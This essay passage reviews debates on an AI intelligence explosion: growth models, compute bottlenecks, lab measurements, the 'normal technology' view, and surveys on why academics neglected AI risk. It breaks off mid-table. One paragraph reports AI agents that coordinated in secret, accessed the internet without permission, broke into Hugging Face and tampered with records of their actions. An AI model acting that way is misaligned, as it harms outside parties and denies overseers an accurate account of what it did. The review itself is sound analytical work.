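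### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* has two parts:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ difficulty

Effort here means the amount of design work, adjusted for quality, and difficulty means how much of that work a given improvement takes. An explosion follows if AI supplies more and more of the effort while difficulty stays low.

Bostrom derived growth that heads towards infinity by assuming that intelligence becomes easier to improve as it rises. He supported this by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by using vastly more labour and capital.

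Katja Grace questioned whether effort matters as much as the model implies. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reports that she found surprisingly little evidence that a technology improves much faster when it gets more funding. If so, extra effort from machines might not speed up progress much either. But funding is a poor stand-in for effort here, because more money mostly buys more researchers of the usual kind, whereas a better AI system might be a faster or more capable researcher.

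Hanson argued that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it, and one project could not race ahead of everyone else. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he added that most innovation consists of many small steps, with an occasional bigger one. Muehlhauser reproduces a list of Hanson's reasons, one of which is that many distinct parts of the human brain seem to contribute to each task.

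Notes that Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, kept of a conversation with Hanson contain a good reply. A capable AI system might be very complicated inside, yet a few learning algorithms could have produced all that complexity. Large language models have since turned out rather like this, because broadly similar training gives them a wide range of abilities. Hanson has done better on his other point, since no company has so far left all its rivals far behind. His objection also allows a fast rise in ability that many companies share. (He told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks very unlikely.)

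Brundage also quotes Yoshua Bengio, who suggested in 2015 that AI research might one day hit a wall of complexity that human intelligence faces too. Bengio noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. By September 2026 he had joined Chan, Winter and colleagues in arguing, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), that governments should urgently prepare for an explosion. So had Eric Horvitz, who chaired the sceptical AAAI panel. Others in the group work at OpenAI and Anthropic and have a stake in how powerful AI is expected to become, but this is hardly true of Bengio, who has urged staff to leave such companies.

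### The growth equation

One equation can express most of this disagreement. Let *A* be the ability of AI systems, starting at 1, and let *g* be its growth rate at the start. Then suppose that

growth rate of *A* = *g* × *A*^*k*

The exponent *k* describes how the growth rate of *A* changes as AI improves. Growth slows if *k* is below zero and speeds up if *k* is above zero. If *k* is zero, the growth rate stays constant and *A* grows exponentially. Each doubling of *A* takes 1/2^*k* times as long as the one before.

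| *k* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 years | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| −0.5 | 1.4 years | 23 years | 75 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 17 hours | just under 2 years |

After ten doublings, *A* is 1,024 times its starting level. For any *k* above zero, the later doublings become so short that infinitely many fit into a finite time, about 3.4 years when *k* is 0.5 and two years when *k* is 1 (the halving timetable).

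Bostrom's model fits this equation. If AI does all the design work, effort is proportional to *A*, and the value of *k* depends on how difficulty changes with *A*. If difficulty stays constant, *k* is 0. If difficulty is inversely proportional to *A*, as Bostrom assumed, *k* is 1. If difficulty is proportional to *A*, *k* is −1 and ability grows by the same amount each year.

Economists get *k* from two other quantities. In the version that Ord sets out, *A* measures efficiency, so doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Twice as many researchers do less than twice as much, because they duplicate each other's work. They multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. Meanwhile the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The result is

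*k* = λ − β

With fixed computing hardware, growth accelerates if the extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it. Thorstad therefore has to show that this difficulty rises faster than the workforce grows, not just that it rises.

Thorstad's semiconductor example doesn't show this. If chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times, so an eighteen-fold rise in the effort needed works out to about 14 percent per doubling. An automated workforce that doubled whenever chip capacity did would easily outgrow that increase. The number of human researchers could not grow that fast, which is why the industry found the increase so expensive. The example therefore supports an explosion if machines can do all the work and nothing else holds them up. Thorstad's strongest arguments, about bottlenecks and physical limits,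 concern whether that condition holds.

### Compute, experiments and waiting

AI researchers need computing power ("compute") to test their ideas. Adding researchers may achieve little if they have to wait for the same chips.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, so that *k* is 0.2 and growth accelerates. Now suppose experiments account for half of research effort and the compute for them is fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises total effort by only about 41 percent, so λ in effect falls to 0.35, *k* becomes −0.15, and growth slows. If researchers can do nothing without more compute, λ falls to zero and *k* to −0.5. If they can manage with fewer experiments, *k* stays nearer 0.2.

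Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two models. In their main model, compute and research labour substitute well for each other, so an explosion could go ahead without much more compute. In the other, experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, so extra labour is almost useless without extra compute. They had little data on wages or research compute. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about how a very large system will behave, but researchers can already extrapolate from some very small ones and may get better at it.

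Tasks that only people can do have a similar effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes making AI run on less compute from making it able to do more kinds of research task. Running on less compute allows more AI researchers per chip, but because the tasks complement each other, those researchers can't fully make up for the tasks that still require people. The model leaves out compute shortages, so it can't show whether they would stop an explosion.

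*k* can also change along the way. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the process and then stalls on another. If two steps each use half the compute, cutting one step's use by a factor of a hundred reduces the total by just under half, and cutting it by a factor of a million saves hardly any more. Some steps also have little room left to improve. Software that already runs at 50 percent of the best possible efficiency can at most become twice as efficient.

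Ord, a philosopher who has written a book on existential risk, adds a limit that doesn't depend on *k*. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but each cycle of improvement takes time, and training a large model can take three months or more. If that time can't shrink towards zero, ability can't reach infinity in a finite time, however much each generation improves on the last. Ord thinks it more plausible that growth will speed up as machines take over from people, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

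Some of the dispute is about what counts as an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for ability that goes to infinity in finite time, whereas Chan and colleagues mean years of progress compressed into months or less. Someone could consistently agree with Thorstad that intelligence won't keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude, and with Chan and colleagues that progress might be extremely fast over the next few years.

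### What the measurements show so far

Cunningham and colleagues, mostly economists, estimated whether AI progress can now accelerate without more people or chips. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. On their figures, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI ability. Progress would accelerate on its own if those seven points made research at least three times as productive, which requires a gain of about 15 percent per point.

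They roughly estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that the actual gain in research productivity is 9 percent per point. At that rate, seven points don't quite double productivity, so *k* is below zero for now. They add that the gain has been rising and could pass the threshold in the near future.

This result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would exceed it. But research effort may now be growing much faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months.

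Chan and colleagues rely on a different calculation of what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. In it, growth accelerates if the ratio of λ to β is above 1, and central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. If the ratio stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. They acknowledge that the data are limited. The calculation also leaves out the bottlenecks that Thorstad considers likely.

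Better data may not settle the matter soon, because the outcomes diverge slowly at first when *k* is close to zero. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about 14 years when *k* is −0.1 and seven and a half when it is 0.1. For each of the first two doublings, the two cases differ by less than two months, and nobody can measure AI ability that precisely.

Google DeepMind provided evidence for both sides in autumn 2026. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.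 But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI might be doing much of the extra work needed just to keep progress steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have used the phrase loosely, for any AI that helps to build its successors. Still, if self-improvement was already so important, it is hard to see why it wasn't mentioned in October as a reason for Argon's score. The October report is the better evidence, because it contains measurements and a company has little reason to play down its own progress.

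Anthropic's experience looks different. Chan and colleagues cite its report that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. METR's estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before also suggests a real acceleration. But a single doubling is compatible with any value of *k*, since it could be a one-time gain from engineers adopting a useful tool. For *k* to be above zero, faster progress would have to speed up progress further.

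Macroeconomists have often expected much less from AI. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would raise total productivity by less than 1 percent over ten years. He considered which existing tasks AI could profitably take over and left out the possibility that it would transform research itself. His estimate is therefore a poor guide to whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but it suggests that automating ordinary tasks would add little to productivity.

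Fisher and Severini see the wider dispute as one about history, and point to the assumptions people make about the shape of technological change. Kurzweil, for instance, accepted that each technology levels off, but argued that a steeper successor then replaces it, so that progress as a whole keeps accelerating. A sceptic sees the levelling off in the same record. Engineering measurements could not settle that disagreement, but the narrower question about *k* depends partly on how AI companies spend their money and how much more their researchers get done, both of which can be measured.

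### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offered policymakers the best-known alternative to planning for superintelligence. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies enormously over decades. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and getting people to adopt those products, and they expect adoption to be slow. Factory owners, for example, took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

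Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to slow the adoption of AI. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own doctors, and this takes longer when a mistake would be more dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power. They expect people to keep control of advanced AI by limiting what it may do, checking its work and monitoring it, and they think more and more jobs will consist of these tasks.

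They advise governments to favour resilience over prevention by strengthening defences against many possible harms, such as cyberattacks, and improving society's ability to recover from them. They oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few actors, which they think would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power and would create single points of failure. Much of this advice is good whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming.

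Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence for slow adoption from a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

But adoption across the economy can be slow while AI research speeds up. An AI company that improves a model can use it to develop the next one almost at once, because it has no outside customer to persuade and usually needs no regulator's approval. Cunningham and colleagues model the narrow abilities that improve algorithms separately from the broad ones that most businesses need, and show that the narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones.

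The diffusion argument also assumes that somebody decides where to use AI. Chan and colleagues describe one of the summer's escapes, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. Instead, the agents coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had not chosen to adopt the agents. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that better security is the kind of resilience they want, but a society has less time to build it if the attackers improve every few weeks.

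### The case for preparing anyway

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a case for preparation that doesn't require *k* to be above zero. They work at Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The compute available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and models become about ten times more efficient to run, so the number of AI researchers that companies could run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold. AI research effort is still small, but if it kept growing at that rate until it matched human effort, it would be many times larger than human effort within another year. They conclude that a century's worth of technological progress would probably follow in less than ten years.

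"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes the last century happening at ten times the speed, while politicians still think at the ordinary speed. The Manhattan Project drops an atomic bomb three months after it begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

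The argument is weakest in its step from research effort to technological progress. Twenty-five times as many AI researchers could not run a clinical trial 25 times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that fields with slow or expensive experiments would speed up less, and that effective compute for training would probably grow about fivefold a year over the coming decade, compared with more than tenfold in the past. Even a fraction of the speed-up they predict would strain institutions that take years to pass a law.

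They want governments to start on tasks that would be hard to do in a hurry, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize power and deciding what rights digital beings should have. They argue that a later AI system might help with some of these, but that an agreement to share power is easier to reach before anyone knows who will hold it.

Thorstad draws the opposite lesson from slower growth, which he thinks gives people time to learn and react, and rivals time to compete, so that no single AI system gains control. Safety work done too early may also be designed for machines that nobody ends up building, just as safeguards for the rule-based programs of the 1980s would be of little use for today's models. This was a stronger reason to wait when self-improving AI was hypothetical. Researchers can now study the systems that write most of the code at the leading companies, and the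 next few generations will probably resemble them.

The two sides disagree less about policy than about theory. Chan and colleagues want governments to find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, and help society adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour gathering better evidence and strengthening society's defences, and would object mainly to constraints that leave AI in the hands of a few companies. A law requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour would help both sides. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on spending on AI labour, and estimates of *k* will remain rough without it.

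## Existential-risk researchers: neglect as a mistake and its causes

Many people who want governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion also think academics made a mistake by ignoring it for so long. Chalmers called academics' resistance a shame. Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, goes much further and compares people who doubt the danger to people who deny climate change. To support this charge, he has to show that the subject deserved more work than it got, and that scholars avoided it for reasons that had little to do with its merits.

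### Stakes and lead time

The argument from stakes works even for people who think a catastrophe is unlikely. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median answer of 10 percent if AI advances rapidly by 2030 and 2 percent if it advances slowly. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, so even the lower figure amounts to at least 16 million expected deaths, far more than is at stake in most academic subjects.

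Yampolskiy pushes the argument too far. He writes that even the tiniest probability outweighs scepticism when multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe". If the value is infinite, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it is as bad as a one-in-two chance, so nobody could use the rule to decide which danger to study first.

Yampolskiy's argument from lead time is better. He thinks making a safe AI system will take longer than making an AI system, so safety researchers need to start early. Suppose the safety work takes 30 years. If dangerous AI is 50 years away, researchers could wait 20 years and still finish in time. If it is 20 years away, they are already ten years late. The example shows that the date matters a great deal, although Yampolskiy concludes that it is irrelevant. Since nobody knows either number, and starting too late would be far worse than starting too early, it makes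 sense for at least some people to start now.

In a longer survey from 2023, Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a reply to Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars. According to the reply, companies are already putting enormous resources into making AI more capable, so a fairer comparison would be planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. This was a good reply to Ng in 2015, but it would have been a poor one in 1965, when nobody was investing in AI on that scale.

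The same survey includes a harder objection from the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared designing safety mechanisms for AGI to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that AI safety researchers have published a great deal. These publications show that people can do such work in advance, but not that any of it will be useful, a doubt Thorstad shares. But Littman's objection applies mainly to engineers. A philosopher could have examined step 4 of Good's argument in 1970 without knowing how the machine would work, and a political scientist could have asked who would control it.

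### The causes they propose

Yampolskiy borrows his definitions from descriptions of climate-change denial. He mostly reserves "AI risk skepticism" for doubts about future superintelligent systems, because he accepts that the evidence about them is weaker. He also defines an "AI safety skeptic" as someone who accepts the danger but doubts that anyone can make AI safe.

These labels are less neutral than they look. He defines sceptics as people who reject a scientific consensus, but the consensus he describes on superintelligence is among AI safety researchers, many of whom entered the field because they already thought the danger was real. The 2023 survey sorts sceptical views by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes they are all mistaken.

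He and others who regard the neglect as an error give five main causes for it:

1. *Unfamiliarity.* Many critics have not read the literature or have met only weak versions of the arguments. Yampolskiy includes AI researchers in this, and compares them to an expert on cement who knows nothing special about where to put a building's emergency exits.
2. *Resemblance to science fiction.* Researchers associate the subject with the *Terminator* films and treat it as pseudoscience.
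3. *Failed promises.* AI researchers have repeatedly promised more than they delivered, so academics discount the next big prediction.
4. *Career and funding risk.* A scholar who raises the subject may look foolish, and public alarm could lead to regulation or another "AI winter", a period when funding dries up. After Yampolskiy and a co-author wrote about how someone might build a malevolent AI on purpose, senior researchers contacted them to worry about what the paper would do to funding.
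5. *Psychological bias.* People tend to think that bad things will happen to somebody else, and to read new information as confirming what they already believe. The risk researcher Seth Baum adds that the prospect of a machine cleverer than oneself is a threat to one's self-worth, which is a motive to reject it.

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) suggest another cause in *The Paradox of Doom*. They argue that people who acknowledge a risk of human extinction become more impatient and so invest less in preventing it. If the risk is 1 percent each year, there is about a 61 percent chance that anyone will be alive to enjoy a benefit 50 years away. The risk of a person's own death discourages investment less, because their children can still enjoy the benefit. The theory might explain why a government that believes in the danger spends little on preventing it, but it can't explain why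 a sociologist has never considered the danger.

Yampolskiy's list is flawed because it can be used to dismiss any critic. It classes critics who don't work on AI as non-experts, those who do as the wrong kind of expert, and those who have read the literature as having misunderstood it or having a conflict of interest. Thorstad has read the literature and published detailed objections, and the list gives no good reason to dismiss him. To his credit, Yampolskiy discloses that he would benefit if his field flourished. He also makes a testable claim, that it is hard for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced.

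### Field's survey of 111 AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how much of this literature they knew. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people. Most had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Field also invited fellows from an AI safety programme in Cambridge, who made up most of the safety researchers in the sample. Of the 111 experts who took part, about two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and just under a tenth were safety researchers.

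Respondents rated their knowledge of four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Their answers on the safety terms were as follows:

| Term | Meaning | Had at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Evaluating and controlling systems more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Very different goals leading to the same sub-goals | 63% |
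| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

Almost everyone knew the two easier machine-learning terms, but for each of the two harder ones, more than 40 percent had either never heard of it or only heard of it. So some of the unfamiliarity with safety terms is probably due to ordinary specialisation. The paper's abstract also overstates the gap, because it gives 21 percent as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, when this is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

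The experts then rated nine statements. About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43 percent thought such risks were generally overstated and 42 percent thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field found that the answers formed two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Experts who knew the safety terms leaned towards the second. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of those who didn't.

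Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the survey is weak support for this:

- The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion.
- The safety researchers could have produced most of that correlation. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they also scored two points higher than everyone else on knowledge of the term, which seems likely given their jobs, this small group alone would give a correlation of roughly −0.2.
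- People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry may come first.
- A person can know an idea without knowing its name. About 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

Field also found that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the rest, so a sceptic could just as easily attribute their worry to this difference in knowledge.

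An experiment within the survey tested more directly whether knowledge causes concern, and was the only part that could have shown this. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts: an excerpt on AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an excerpt from Bill Joy's essay, a vivid forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance, so the experiment didn't show that knowledge causes concern. However, only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so it could have detected only a large effect, and five minutes of reading isn't enough to master a literature.

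The written comments fit some of the other proposed causes. One respondent said the reading reminded them of Kurzweil's habit of extending Moore's law until computers match the brain. Another said the top misconception was that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". The first comment is also a substantive objection, because extending a trend can mislead.

Most of the people Field emailed did not answer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which consulted 272 experts, acknowledges that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than experts in general. Field admits the same possibility, so the 77 percent may well be too high.

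There is better evidence that newcomers can change their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard that heard a talk and a two-sided conversation about AI. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if nobody impedes its development, rose from 50 to 70 percent, and the estimates of people who had known least about the subject changed most. But this audience had chosen to come and was already extremely worried. The comparison also can't show whether a good talk by a sceptic would have lowered the newcomers' estimates just as much.

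### Eight weeks of argument

If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, intelligent sceptics should change their minds after enough reading and discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people the opportunity to do both in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

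Of the eleven sceptics, nine were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and two were experts on particular risks. The other eleven participants were concerned about AI, and most of them worked on AI safety or related research. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century in history, and most of them questioned AI risk specialists in seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

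They were forecasting an "existential catastrophe", which the organisers defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median forecasts were:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (start of project) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (end of project) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
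| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

After eight weeks of argument, the two sides were almost as far apart as before, and the arguments accounted for little of the small change in their forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously. One of them had gone from 60 to 30 percent.

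Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result either. At the end, each side listed the best arguments for the other's position, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. The sceptics were as confident as their opponents that very capable AI would come, but they doubted that it would come soon enough, have the goal of harming people, or manage to kill everybody. They also distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning.

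The sceptics largely accepted that the stakes make even a small risk serious. One said that even a 1 percent risk would be high, and another thought the policy response to a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity should be the same as for a 25 percent chance. They still put the probability of an existential catastrophe more than 150 times lower than the concerned side did.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. But the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theory. The escapes of summer 2026 come fairly close to this, so it would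 be worth asking the same 22 people again.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann that makes such a stalemate seem strange. Perfectly rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start from the same beliefs, know one another's probabilities and all know that everyone is rational. But these two groups started from different beliefs. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants began with the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species that drove many large mammals to extinction. To get from 0.12 percent to 20 percent, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely to turn up if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't, and eight weeks of conversation will rarely supply that.

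Participants in adversarial collaborations often keep their views, whatever the subject. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of participating scholars described a change in beliefs, 24 percent described none, and about 41 percent gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

The study is a limited test of whether unfamiliarity explains scepticism. Rosenberg and colleagues picked the sceptics from a 2022 tournament, where they had debated existential risks and still put AI extinction below 1 percent. This selection had probably already excluded anyone the arguments could easily persuade. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, also recommended several of the concerned participants. Even so, the study counts against Yampolskiy's claim about sharp minds, since the sceptics were capable people who spent about two working weeks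 on the subject.

The 2022 tournament has since provided some evidence about whose instincts were better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts on the risks gave it 8.6 percent. AI did reach that level by then. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and the experts 24.6 percent. These results count against the sceptics' sense of how fast AI moves. But across all 38 questions with known answers, forecasters' accuracy was unrelated to their views on existential risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that assumes nothing will change, so the sceptics' starting assumption is usually a good one, although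 it failed on AI.

### Fear of looking like a crackpot

Field and colleagues looked at a different cause by asking AI researchers about automated AI research and how freely the people around them discussed it. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

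Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share would probably be much lower among AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues found seven of them by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through relevant conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and contacts, some of them from an AI safety training programme that also funded the study. People who found the subject silly also had little reason to take part.

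The interviews are better evidence of what researchers feel able to say. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised these ideas in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people discuss them freely in Silicon Valley. A professor said that scepticism is part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. By contrast, everyone interviewed at the companies said that people there regularly discuss self-improving AI. One scientist said that the leaders raise the worries themselves and encourage staff to think about them.

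This only modestly supports the career-risk explanation. The "crackpot" remark came from one student. The most alarming remark, that academics can't talk about the subject or they will "lose funding or something", came from a scientist at an AI company, describing academia from outside. Neither described a lost job or grant. Field alone sorted the interviews into themes, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. The team used Claude for some of the figures, and Claude is made by Anthropic, whose staff were among the interviewees.

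Speaking up is probably also less risky for a researcher's career now, given that Hinton and Bengio warn of extinction and a major conference holds workshops on self-improvement. Career risk more plausibly explains silence in 1995 or 2009 than silence today, and it is a more plausible explanation for junior scholars than for professors with permanent posts. It is unclear whether it ever deterred anthropologists or ethicists, because almost all the interviewees worked in or near AI research.

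Another explanation some participants gave for the difference between companies and universities was that "deep believers" leave academia to join the companies, so company staff would be unusually convinced even if working there changed nobody's mind. Investors also reward companies for large promises, while reviewers reward academics for criticism. A former company scientist disagreed, and thought that insiders believe in rapid progress because they have repeatedly seen sceptical arguments turn out to be false.

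One way to separate these explanations would be to follow researchers who move from universities to AI companies, and to ask for their views before and after. Remarks about China provide a small hint in the meantime. A professor there told the interviewers that Chinese AI companies mostly want to make money from applications, and that people in China don't think an intelligence explosion is possible or expect it to be years away. If that is right, working close to advanced AI is not enough to produce belief in an explosion. (The "certainty trough", the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's finding that makers are less certain about a technology than its committed users, would also lead one to expect more doubt inside the companies.)

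The company staff in these interviews took self-improvement and its risks more seriously than the academics did. This fits poorly with Yampolskiy's argument that people whose salaries and stock options depend on AI would refuse to see its dangers, as tobacco companies did with cigarettes. Critics attribute the staff's concern to the same stock options, arguing that talk of enormous power attracts investors. If a financial interest can explain both denial and alarm, it is of very little use in predicting which one a person will express.

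### Causes and truth

Each side often tries to explain why the other believes what it does. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks podcast arguments about AI risk into their steps. Six speakers argued that complacency and denial are delaying work on safety. Two argued that fiction and culture have conditioned the public to fear AI, and one argued that talk of existential risk comes from men who feel that smarter machines threaten their status. Baum used nearly the same threat to explain why people refuse to believe in superintelligence. Both explanations could be true of some people, but neither affects how likely superintelligence is.

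The cause of an opinion can still affect how much weight it deserves. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an academic has a 90 percent chance of staying silent about an intelligence explosion if one is unlikely, but only a 30 percent chance if one is likely. Someone who starts out undecided should then respond to that academic's silence by lowering the probability that an explosion is likely from 50 to 25 percent. But if fear for their career raised the academic's 30 percent chance of silence to 85, the same silence should lower the probability only to about 49 percent. Showing that academics were afraid therefore makes each one's silence very weak evidence against an explosion, but doesn't make it evidence for one.

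The same goes for belief. If an AI company hires mainly people who already expect an intelligence explosion, their agreement is little evidence that one will happen, because a survey of the staff would find it whether or not they were right. This doesn't weaken their arguments and measurements, which anyone can check without knowing why they joined the company.

Some causes make a belief depend on the facts. The former company scientist had seen predictions of failure turn out wrong, and would presumably have been less confident if AI had stalled. Older academics doubted AI after decades of unmet promises, presumably more than they would have if it had delivered. Both experiences are evidence, though more about how quickly AI improves than about whether each generation of machines would design a better one.

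## What AI researchers and the public say in surveys

Field's survey and the 25 interviews reached few AI researchers, and many of those already cared about AI risk. Two much larger surveys seem to contradict each other. In one, 3.4 percent of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI, while in the other, half gave AI at least a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

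### Worries in the researchers' own words

The lower figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a study by science and technology studies scholars at University College London (UCL). They identified 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited a random 99,516 of them to take a survey that ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The survey was completed by 5,318 people, and the team analysed the answers of 4,260 of them. About 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations, and three-quarters said their job mostly involved AI.

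One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted these by hand into 51 categories and could put one answer in up to three of them. A selection of the results:

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
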